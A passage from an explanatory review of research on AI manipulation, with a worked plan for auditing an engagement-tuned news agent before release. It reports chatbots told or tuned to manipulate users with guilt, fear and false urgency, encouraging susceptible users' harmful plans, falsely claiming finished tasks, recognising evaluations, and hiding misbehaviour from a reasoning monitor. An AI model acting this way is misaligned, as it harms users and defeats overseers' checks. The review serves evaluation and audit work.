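The cards were as one-sided as the chatbot, so the comparison shows what a conversation adds to the effect of reading slanted material, but not how people would have decided with balanced information.

The researchers counted a belief as flipped if a participant who initially opposed the promoted side crossed the midpoint of the scale. If a participant was initially neutral or already agreed, they counted the belief as strengthened when the participant moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who began at 60 had to reach 80.

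Participants then had two chances to act. In the policy experiments, for example, they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus. They believed these choices were real until the researchers explained the study afterwards.

A language model measured propensity by checking Gemini's replies for eight manipulative cues: appeals to guilt, exaggerated fears, attacks on an out-group, doubt about the people and institutions around the user, doubt about the user's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. This judge was correct about 95% of the time on clear examples but only 57% on a set of difficult ones, so the resulting counts are rough.

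### Results by domain and country

The table shows the percentage of participants with each outcome, calculated from the study's counts.

| | Cards | Hidden goal | Told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy:** belief strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Belief flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Signed a petition | 34 | 39 | 40 |
| Donated | 12 | 15* | 15* |
| **Finance:** belief strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
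| Belief flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Asked for a financial adviser | 17 | 19* | 20* |
| Invested their bonus | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| **Health:** belief strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59* |
| Belief flipped | 46 | 41* | 55 |
| Asked for a health adviser | 20 | 21* | 21* |
| Paid for a trial of the supplement | 10 | 10* | 11* |

*The difference from the cards could be due to chance.

Compared with the cards, Gemini had the most influence in finance and the least in health. When given only a hidden goal, it strengthened health beliefs less often than the cards did. Participants rated the health chatbot as less knowledgeable and more repetitive than the others. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's built-in health safeguards may have made it duller.

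This ranking of the domains depends heavily on the cards. When told to manipulate, Gemini strengthened the beliefs of 49% of finance participants, a smaller share than in policy or health. Finance still shows the largest effect because the finance cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17%. The health cards were written as reviews by other users, which people may find more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

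Outcomes also varied by country. Indian participants differed significantly from British or American ones in 22 of 24 comparisons. In policy and health, Indians were more willing to sign up or spend money, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. In the study's table, British and American participants differed in only 5 of 12 comparisons, including political donations, which Americans made more often.

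These tests pooled the experimental conditions, and the policies and some of the funds differed between countries. They show that people in the three countries responded differently to the tasks, but not that manipulation works better in one country than another. Testing a model where people will use it is still sensible, because a British result may not hold in India.

### Why a count of bad outputs is not enough

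In the policy conversations, the judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the model had been told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. But participants changed their beliefs and signed petitions about equally often in both conditions.

Participants were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely where it attacked an out-group or cast doubt on the people and institutions around the participant. These are only correlations, and Gemini may have appealed to guilt mainly when a participant was already resisting.

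Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model tries to manipulate users does not reliably predict how well the manipulation works. So a developer who reduced the rate of replies flagged as manipulative from 30% to 9% could not assume that users were any less influenced. Counting these replies is still worthwhile, because trying to deceive someone is wrong even if it fails.

The evidence for this conclusion is limited because the researchers counted cues only in the policy experiments, the one domain where they had validated the judge. In health, telling Gemini to manipulate raised the share of flipped beliefs from 41% to 55%, but the number of extra cues it used is unknown. Across all three domains, the instruction significantly changed three of the twelve outcomes.

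Even in policy, manipulation may have added some influence despite the similar outcomes. For flipped beliefs, the margin of error on the difference between 46% and 49% runs from about −3 to +10 percentage points. Gemini may also have used cues in place of good arguments, losing as much influence as it gained. The efficacy measure counts everyone who changed their mind, whether a false fear or a sound argument convinced them.

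### Persuasive power without manipulation

A model can be very persuasive without being told to use any of these tactics. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. The researchers come mainly from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. In the experiments on political opinions, they told the models to persuade people by providing information.

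In the first experiment, ordinary people moved their partners' agreement with a policy by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved it by 8.3 points, and the AI models by about 13. In a later experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with people who had an unrelated chat, those who talked to Claude Opus 4.6 gave 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional fundraisers gave 7 pence more.

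The models' advantage seems to come from the amount of information they can supply. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the models to a similar length and speed, checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and the models did no better than debaters who had extra coaching.

True and false claims were about equally associated with a change of opinion, and the share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people thought their partner had lied. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Two models could therefore get the same persuasion score even if one informed people and the other misled them.

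Counting manipulative cues might not distinguish these models either. Some of the eight cues in the DeepMind study can involve falsehoods, such as false promises and invented dangers, but none covers false claims in general. A model that won people over with dozens of confident claims, several of them invented, could pass such a test, so an auditor would also have to check the claims.

Most of the persuasion also wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the participants again five to ten months later, the AI models' effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. They detected no remaining effect from the human persuaders and no effect on donations. An efficacy test that ends with the conversation may therefore greatly overstate lasting influence, though someone who talks to a chatbot every day gives it many more chances to persuade them.

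### Benchmarks of manipulative chatbots

Most benchmarks count bad outputs without using human participants. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tests for dark patterns, a term from software design for features that steer users against their own intentions. It uses 660 prompts designed to provoke six kinds of behaviour. Fourteen models answered the prompts, and three of those models also judged all the answers.

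| Pattern | What counts | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | Changing the meaning of a text when asked to summarise or rephrase it | 79% |
| User retention | Fostering a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Producing harmful content, such as misinformation | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Presenting itself as a person | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
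| Sycophancy | Dishonestly reinforcing the user's views | 13% |

The overall rate was 48%, ranging from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. The models were being provoked, so these rates do not measure how often ordinary users would meet such behaviour. Some categories also fit manipulation poorly. A model that writes misinformation on request is not manipulating the person who asked for it, and one that changes the meaning of a summary may simply have made a mistake.

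In a test by Kran and colleagues, GPT-4 showed brand bias in 64% of its answers, but it could have picked up the preference from its training data without anyone intending it. The test examines only what models write, so it can't establish the paper's claim that some are "explicitly designed" to favour their developers' products.

All 14 models are now old. Liu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *DarkBench+*, extended the test to nearly 40 models and 2,088 prompts in Chinese and English. They report significant risks of manipulation in the reasoning that some models show users before answering. Manipulation is plausible there, since users may take this reasoning as an honest account of how the model reached its answer.

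DarkBench uses single prompts, but manipulation often develops over a conversation. *CogManip* (2026) therefore tests 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, over several turns. GPT-4o plays the human user, and a version of the same model judges the result. Simulated users may provoke more manipulation than real people. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with a language model, the share of Gemini's replies containing manipulative cues rose from 30.3% to 64.5% when Gemini was told to manipulate, and from 8.8% to 22.3% when it was given only a hidden goal.

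Other tests measure whether a model will obey a request to persuade someone of something harmful. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost always refused on extreme topics such as radicalisation. Gemini 3 Pro, the model in the DeepMind study, complied with almost any request. Such refusals protect people from someone who wants to misuse a model, but they are weak evidence of whether the model manipulates its own users unprompted.

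A model's result on one test is also a poor guide to its result on another. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) ran six leading models through 13,590 scenarios in six settings, from negotiations to multi-step office work, and ranked the models in each setting by how often they manipulated. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.055, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

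The causes of manipulation also varied. Instructions and incentives were the main causes when a model could gain by lying about what it would do later, while task difficulty mattered most when it could gain by misrepresenting facts. A single score for "manipulativeness" therefore leaves out most of what a developer needs to know, since a model that negotiates honestly may still claim to have finished a task that was too hard for it.

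### Language models that choose posts

Language models can also influence people by choosing what they read. Bluesky's feed builder Attie, for example, uses Claude to assemble a feed from a user's description. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) audited how GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash select real posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit.

In each trial, a model received 100 posts and picked ten. The researchers ran 100 trials for every combination of three models, three platforms and six instructions, for a total of 5,400 trials. Across these trials, the models were shown 540,000 posts and picked 54,000. The researchers describe this as 540,000 simulated selections, but that is the number of posts shown.

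One instruction was neutral ("Rank these posts"). The others asked for posts that were interesting to a general audience, popular, engaging, informative or likely to start a debate. The engagement instruction asked for posts that would get the most likes, shares and comments. The models received only the text of each post, cut to 200 characters, with no information about its author, its actual engagement or the reader.

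The next table compares the posts the models picked with all the posts they could have picked. Polarisation and toxicity are scored from 0 to 1, and sentiment from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive).

| Difference from the pool | Engaging | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Polarisation | +0.157 | +0.149 |
| Toxicity | +0.095 | −0.087 |
| Sentiment | −0.105 | +0.027 |

When asked to select for engagement, the models chose more toxic and more negative posts. The increase in toxicity was large for Claude (+0.138) and Gemini (+0.120) but small for GPT-4o mini (+0.028). All three models avoided toxic posts when asked for informative ones. An operator can therefore make a feed considerably more or less toxic by changing one sentence of the prompt.

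The preference for polarised posts hardly changed. It was about as strong under the informative instruction as under the engaging one, and stronger under the neutral one (+0.208). Pagan and colleagues conclude that leaving out an objective does not make a model neutral.

However, the audit's polarisation score may mostly measure whether a post is about public affairs. The average score was 0.45 on X, 0.80 on Bluesky and 0.82 on Reddit, almost the same as each platform's share of posts about news and social concerns (45%, 78% and 82%). The models also picked far more news and fewer posts about daily life under the neutral instruction. A preference for news over daily life is much less worrying than a preference for divisive opinions, and the audit does not clearly separate the two.

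The models also favoured left-leaning authors on X, whose share of the selected posts was about nine percentage points higher than their share of the pool. The models could only have inferred an author's politics from the text. Right-leaning authors were under-represented on average under every instruction except the engaging one. Gauthier et al. and Morosini et al. found that X's own ranked feed tilted to the right, so replacing a conventional ranking with a language model could change the direction of a feed's bias as well as its size.

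### EU rules and developers' frameworks

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. It also bans systems that exploit weaknesses due to age, disability or social or economic situation. Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. They cover systems that distort behaviour in effect as well as those meant to do so, which matters if a system drifts towards manipulation without anyone intending it.

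The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers show that they comply with the AI Act. It names harmful manipulation as one of four risks that developers of the most capable models should assess and reduce, along with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI.

As Akbulut and colleagues point out, both the Act and the Code define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A count of manipulative cues is therefore weak evidence of whether a company has broken the law. An efficacy test gives better evidence, but researchers cannot ethically cause participants significant harm. They have to use evidence that people paid for an imaginary supplement as a proxy for evidence that people would stop taking a medicine they need.

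Developers' frameworks treat manipulation differently. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the dangerous capabilities it monitors under its Frontier Safety Framework. It published efficacy results when it released Gemini 3 Pro, but the counts of manipulative cues appeared only in the later study. OpenAI had removed persuasion from the capabilities tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, leaving the subject to its rules on model behaviour and use.

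A framework built around capabilities measures how well a model could manipulate people. Training on engagement might make the model manipulate people more often without changing how well it can do so. A company's chatbot could then become steadily more manipulative while still passing the company's own capability test.

### Finished models and optimised ones

All these tests examine a finished model, usually under instructions written by the researchers. Pagan and colleagues' instruction to be engaging comes closest to testing engagement optimisation, but it shows only what a model predicts people will react to. Training on real reactions would teach the model what people actually react to, and might produce tactics that no one has listed. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, chatbots learned from ratings alone to encourage the harmful plans of a susceptible 2% of users. Averaging results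 over thousands of crowd workers could easily hide such behaviour.

A test result also applies only to the version tested. If a company keeps updating a chatbot with users' ratings, a good result from the spring is weak evidence about the model people are using in the autumn.

El and Zou compared models before and after training, as did Wei and colleagues, but neither team measured whether people came to believe the models' false claims. Akbulut and colleagues measured real people's beliefs but tested only one version of Gemini. An experiment that combined the two designs could show whether optimising a model for engagement makes it more manipulative, more persuasive or both.

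Such an experiment would itself be risky, because records of which conversations changed people's minds are also ideal data for training a more persuasive model. The UK AI Security Institute does not share most of the transcripts from its study, both for this reason and to protect participants' privacy.

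## A worked audit of a content-generating agent before release

A developer that has tuned a model on engagement can run the old and new versions side by side before releasing the new one. Suppose a news publisher has an agent that writes short posts about its articles for the publisher's app and chats with readers who reply. The publisher tunes the agent on records of which posts drew clicks and shares and which chats lasted longest. The publisher then wants to know whether the tuning has made the agent less honest or more manipulative.

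The agent is invented, and the calculations about it are only illustrations. They use two pairs of rates from El and Zou, in which disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts and unsafe encouragement rose from 0.98% to 1.37%.

### Changing one thing at a time

A change to an agent's language model, instructions, tools or stored memories can alter what it writes. In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) gave models identical forum posts, each with a comment disputing it, and recorded how often the models declined to respond. The rates for two successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, differed by 28 percentage points. The rate also varied with the instructions, and one product's default name could point to different model versions on different days. The publisher should therefore record the exact model version, provider, instructions, tools and settings, and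 keep them the same for the tuned and untuned agents.

The untuned agent is the baseline. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) presents a framework for such comparisons, in which each test condition changes one part of a fixed configuration. In the demonstration, six models answered questions about the 2026 American midterm elections using a search tool that always returned the same ten articles for a given question. Hagar repeated every run ten times because a model's answers vary. Each answer was matched with one produced under identical conditions except for a stored memory. The publisher can likewise give both versions of its agent the same articles, none used in tuning, and run them in random order.

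Two more comparisons help to interpret the result. The publisher can tune another copy on randomly chosen drafts instead of popular ones. If that copy drifts as far, the cause is fine-tuning in general, not engagement. The publisher can also compare two batches from the untuned agent, which Kaplan (2026) calls a null test in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. The two batches should differ only by chance, and a larger difference means something is wrong with the measurement. Kaplan also fine-tuned models on known proportions of harmful advice to find how small a shift the instrument could detect.

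Giving both versions the same articles hides any change in which stories the agent chooses, so a misleading selection of accurate posts would pass this test. If the live agent chooses its own stories, the publisher also needs a test in which both versions pick from the same pool of, say, a hundred articles.

### Defining and labelling harm

The publisher should write down what counts as harm before it reads any of the tuned agent's output. Otherwise it could, even unintentionally, choose definitions that make the agent look safe. For the posts, the list might include claims the article does not support, headlines that imply more than the facts, and encouragement of dangerous acts. For the chats, it might include false claims, endorsement of a harmful plan, and guilt or pressure used to keep a reader talking.

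The audit needs a separate result for each harm. In Kaplan's preliminary test, two of the seven kinds of behaviour shifted clearly, but the overall score did not change. Severity also matters, since a slightly inflated death toll is much less serious than an invented accusation.

People must also be able to apply the definitions consistently. Zhang and colleagues began with four categories of response, but agreement on one was only 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. After they merged that category with another, overall agreement on posts from one of their two forums was 0.82.

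The people and models that label the posts should not be told which version wrote each one. If a language model does most of the labelling, it should not be the one that supplied feedback during tuning, because the agent may have learned to produce posts that model rates highly. The publisher also has to keep the labelling model and its instructions fixed. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) reports that practitioners wanted evidence that their auditing tools were reliable and up to date, and recommends recording versions of those tools and testing them periodically.

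### How many posts the audit needs

By a common standard, a test should raise a false alarm no more than 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and detect a change of a given size 80% of the time (80% power). If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rates of harm before and after tuning, and the two samples are independent,

**posts per version = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²**

Detecting a rise from 1.66% to 4.79% takes about 500 posts per version, and detecting a rise from 0.98% to 1.37% takes about 12,000. El and Zou's test sets of 1,024 items were large enough to detect the larger rise. With independent samples of that size, an audit would have only a 13% chance of detecting the smaller one. Labelling the same posts several times makes the labels more consistent, but it doesn't make up for having too few posts.

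Because both versions write about the same articles, the publisher can compare them article by article. If both write a bad post about the same article, or neither does, that article provides no evidence about which version is worse. Pairing therefore helps only if the same articles tend to lead both versions to write bad posts. The table shows how many articles the audit then needs.

| Share of articles with a bad untuned post that also get a bad tuned post | Rise from 1.66% to 4.79% | Rise from 0.98% to 1.37% |
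|---|---|---|
| No more than chance | 500 | 12,000 |
| Half | 380 | 7,100 |
| All | 250 | 2,000 |

The publisher won't know the overlap in advance, so it should plan for little benefit and treat any saving as a bonus.

Many posts about a few articles give less evidence than the same number spread across more articles. An article full of confusing figures may produce several bad posts, which are not independent evidence. If the agent writes ten posts about each of 50 articles, and posts about the same article have a correlation of 0.2, the 500 posts give only about as much evidence as 180 independent ones. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for margins of error that allow for both pairing and clustering. Kaplan follows the same principle by treating six paraphrases of a question as one unit.

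Testing four harms at five stages of tuning takes 20 tests. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 64%. Holm's correction, which the software library *evalci* (2026) applies to every comparison, lowers this chance by requiring the strongest of the 20 results to pass at the 0.25% level instead of 5%, the next at a slightly easier level, and so on. At 0.25%, detecting the larger rise takes about 950 posts per version instead of 500.

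### Correcting for the probe's mistakes

These numbers assume perfect labels. Suppose the publisher's probe has a sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it flags 90% of harmful posts, and a specificity of 98%, meaning that it passes 98% of harmless ones. Then

**reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)**

For the untuned agent, this gives 1.49% from harmful posts and 1.97% from harmless ones, a total of about 3.5%, so more than half of the flagged posts are harmless. For the tuned agent, the reported rate is about 6.2%. The reported rate therefore rises by 80%, while the true rate rises by 189%.

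If the publisher knows how often the probe errs, it can reverse the calculation:

**true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)**

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this formula, which dates from 1978, and gives a margin of error that also covers uncertainty about the probe. When harms are rare, a small mistake about specificity can badly distort the corrected rates. The last row of the next table shows the effect if the publisher assumes that specificity is 97% when it is 98%.

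| | Untuned | Tuned | Difference in points | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True rates | 1.66% | 4.79% | 3.13 | 189% |
| Reported by the probe | 3.46% | 6.22% | 2.75 | 80% |
| Corrected with the wrong specificity | 0.53% | 3.70% | 3.17 | 598% |

The difference in percentage points hardly changes, but the relative increase goes from 80% to 598%. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors largely cancel in a comparison, which is roughly true of the difference but not of the ratio. The publisher should therefore base its decision on the difference.

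People have to label some posts to measure the probe's error rates. El and Zou checked each of their probes on only 20 texts. For disinformation in social media posts, people agreed with the probe on nine of the ten positive examples and nine of the ten negative ones. Nine out of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. Measuring a specificity of 98% to within half a point would take about 3,000 harmless posts.

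Lee and colleagues also suggest running a small pilot, then dividing the human labels unevenly between harmless and harmful posts to minimise the margin of error. For the untuned agent here, their formula implies checking about 28 harmless posts for every harmful one.

A method that takes less work is to have people read every post the probe flags. Out of 1,000 posts per version, the probe would flag about 35 from the untuned agent and 62 from the tuned one. Removing the false alarms would leave about 15 and 43, a ratio close to the true one. The reviewers would also need to read a random sample of unflagged posts to look for harms the probe misses.

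The correction fails if the probe's error rates differ between the two versions. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that reusing one set of human labels for several models assumes the judge is equally accurate on all of them. If tuning makes the agent use more figures, the probe might wrongly flag 4% of its harmless posts instead of 2%. The correction would then make an unchanged true rate of 1.66% appear to have risen to 3.9%. People should therefore label posts from both versions.

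A reported rate of zero needs checking too. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that judged conversations in a live transaction system. The model caught only about one in five of the known failure patterns. Without human labels, such a judge's report of no failures puts no upper limit on the true rate.

Errors also require a larger sample. With this probe, detecting the larger rise takes about 950 posts per version instead of 500, or 1,800 with the stricter standard for 20 tests. Kaplan found that most of the noise came from the models' own variability, so adding questions helped more than improving the judge would. That may not hold for harms this rare, because a judge's false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

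### Looking for the readers an average hides

The chats need separate treatment, because a tuned agent may behave badly only with certain people. Williams and colleagues found this when only 2% of simulated users were susceptible. Suppose 2% of the publisher's readers are susceptible and the tuned agent manipulates them in half of their chats. A random sample of 500 chats would include about ten with susceptible readers, and about five of those would be manipulative. A sample of 500 chats with susceptible readers would contain about 250 manipulative ones.

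The probe's errors make the random sample even less useful. In that sample, the probe would flag four or five real cases and about ten harmless chats. In the targeted sample, it would flag about 225 real cases and five harmless chats. The publisher should report both rates, 1% of all chats and 50% of chats with susceptible readers, because the first alone would make the agent look nearly harmless.

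Susceptible readers may be hard to identify in advance, because the chatbot in the experiments by Williams and colleagues could use a trait as arbitrary as a favourite colour to pick them out. One approach is to find the readers with whom the tuned agent gained most engagement over the untuned one, and read their chats first. Williams and colleagues point out that only those who control the training can check behaviour on the kinds of conversation used in it. An outside auditor would therefore need the publisher's cooperation.

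An audit can also change one detail about the reader while keeping the message the same. Hagar did this by varying the memories an agent stores about its user. One memory recorded that the user distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about the integrity of the election. On average, this memory made the six models 6.3 percentage points more likely to cite an article containing a false or conspiratorial claim. For Claude Opus 5.5, the rate rose from 24% to 54%, while the three OpenAI models never cited such an article. A memory about a houseplant made no detectable difference.

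Records of past chats are a useful source of test cases but may leave out the situations that matter most. For example, an agent tuned to prolong chats may keep lonely readers talking late into the night, when the old agent would have ended the conversation sooner, so the old records would contain few such conversations. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) proposes filling such gaps with targeted trials.

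### Measuring during tuning and deciding when to stop

The publisher should save copies of the agent throughout tuning and test each one. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in the experiments by Williams and colleagues, so the first test should come early. If harm rises while engagement is still improving, the publisher can go back to an earlier copy instead of discarding all the work.

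If the model can reason before it answers, each copy needs testing with reasoning on and off. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice that contained different proportions of subtly harmful answers. Until harmful answers made up 90% of the training set, the model's behaviour with reasoning on looked the same as after training on correct advice. With reasoning off, its behaviour shifted steadily as the proportion grew. A publisher that tested with reasoning on and later disabled it to save money could release an agent whose behaviour it had never measured.

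The rule for stopping should be in writing before the first test, and someone whose job doesn't depend on the launch should apply it. "No significant increase" is a poor rule because a small audit would pass almost anything. If 500 posts from each version show the same rate of about 1.7%, the margin of error still allows a true rise of 1.6 percentage points, which would nearly double the rate. Kaplan's method instead shows how large a change could remain undetected.

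The publisher could decide, for example, that unsupported claims must not rise by more than one percentage point. The agent would pass only if the whole margin of error lay below that limit. If the labels were perfect and the true rate had not changed, an audit would need about 2,600 posts per version to have an 80% chance of passing the agent. This rule gives the publisher a reason to run a large audit. If the agent failed only when the rise was statistically significant, the publisher would have a reason to run a small audit, which would be more likely to miss a real rise.

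A warning should require less evidence than a pass. A rise that is significant at the ordinary 5% level can justify a pause even if it is not significant after Holm's correction, because a false alarm takes a few days of reading, while a missed harm reaches the public. For very serious harms, the limit may have to be zero cases, but even if perfect labels show none in 500 chats, the true rate could still be as high as 0.6%, or 600 cases in every 100,000 chats.

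### Releasing to a few readers

If the agent passes, the publisher can release it to a small, randomly chosen group of readers while everyone else keeps the untuned version. The publisher should stop tuning during this trial so that the results apply to one version. It should keep counting harms and ask both groups what they took from the posts.

If 2% of the audience is susceptible, a trial with 5,000 readers would include about 100 susceptible readers, and one with 500 only about ten. A small trial therefore can't replace the targeted chats. Longer chats shouldn't count as evidence for release either, because the tuning rewarded them and they might result from manipulation.

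If something goes wrong, the publisher must be able to reconstruct what happened. *Auditable Agents* (2026) sets out what a defensible verdict requires: a record of the agent's actions and their circumstances, a stated policy to judge them by, a way to identify the component responsible, and safeguards against altering the record. For this agent, the record would include the source article, the instructions, any stored memories about the reader, and the version of the agent that wrote the reply.

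The audit continues after full release if the publisher keeps tuning the agent with live feedback. The publisher should keep the original untuned agent as the baseline. If it compared each update only with the previous one, unsupported claims could rise by half a point every month, or six points in a year, without breaking the one-point limit.

### What the audit can miss

Before release, the publisher has to rely for most of its chats on simulated readers, which can be caricatures of real ones. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, had language models imitate 1,186 real users of X and reply to the same political posts. When the models saw a user's profile and past posts, their replies usually matched the user's politics more closely, but they also became more extreme and more toxic. One model, DeepSeek, wrote neutral replies for politically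 neutral users 71% of the time when it knew only their leaning, but 13% of the time when it had their profiles and posts. More detail about a reader doesn't guarantee a more realistic simulation.

Simulated readers with exaggerated traits could make the agent look worse than it is, by rewarding partisan posts during tuning or provoking bad replies in tests. They could also hide harm, because a simulated "gullible" reader may reveal their gullibility in every message, while a real one may seem confident and well informed. Using the same simulated readers with both versions of the agent removes some of the distortion, but not if the exaggerated traits affect only the tuned version.

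The publisher can check its simulated readers by showing them pairs of old posts and counting how often they prefer the one that real readers clicked on more. If they do little better than chance, their preferences are no basis for tuning. Even if they predict clicks well, they may not respond realistically to flattery or pressure, so some chats should involve consenting adults, with safeguards and an explanation afterwards.

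Models may also recognise a test and behave better during it. Kaplan found no sign of this but could not rule it out. Models drifted no less on the questions that looked most like tests than on the others. Kaplan also reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. The posts in this audit are fairly safe from this problem because the agent writes about real articles every day. The simulated chats are more vulnerable, especially if they all begin with a tidy description of someone's troubles.

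A probe can find only the harms it was designed to detect, so some readers should compare the two versions without a checklist and describe how they differ. They might notice that the tuned agent ends every post on an unanswered question or no longer mentions uncertainty. The publisher can turn such observations into new definitions, but it should test them on fresh posts, because the posts that suggested a pattern will tend to confirm it.

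### Changing what the tuning rewards

If the agent fails the audit, telling it to be honest is unlikely to be enough, as experiments by El and Zou and by Wei and colleagues showed. The publisher will probably have to change the reward.

One option is a mixed objective, which rewards engagement but subtracts a penalty for each flagged post. Suppose an honest post gets five clicks per 100 readers and a post with an invented detail gets six. The probe used earlier flags harmful posts 88 percentage points more often than harmless ones, so the penalty must exceed about 1.1 clicks for the honest post to score higher. If the invented post gets 15 clicks, the penalty must exceed 11. A fixed penalty can therefore deter slightly popular falsehoods but fail to deter those that spread furthest. The penalty that Wei and colleagues tested roughly halved dishonest tactics.

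A truthfulness constraint is stricter because the publisher discards every flagged draft before considering engagement, however many clicks the draft might get. If 4.79% of drafts contain a false claim, this probe would reduce the share to about 0.5% of the remaining drafts. But those are the false drafts the probe missed, and further tuning could teach the agent to write more like them. Williams and colleagues saw something similar when chatbots learned from borderline conversations that a filter had passed.

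El and Zou also propose using probes during training, and acknowledge that no set of probes will cover every harm. A publisher that trains with probes needs a different probe for its audit, and people to check it. Kaplan describes an experiment by Baker and co-authors (2025) in which researchers penalised a model whenever a monitor caught misbehaviour in its written reasoning. The model kept misbehaving but wrote reasoning that looked innocent.

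The third option is to keep engagement out of the reward and tune the agent on editors' ratings of accuracy, clarity and interest. This removes the direct incentive to manipulate readers, though editors have their own biases and the agent can learn to please them too. The publisher would also still be optimising for engagement indirectly if it tried several versions and released the one with the most clicks.

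For the posts, a truthfulness constraint is probably worth trying first. False posts could explain at most about a third of the largest social media gain in El and Zou's experiments, so an agent might keep much of the benefit by describing true things more vividly. For the chats, it would be wiser not to optimise for engagement, because a reply that flatters a reader, endorses a reckless plan or makes them feel guilty for leaving may contain no false claim for a probe to catch.
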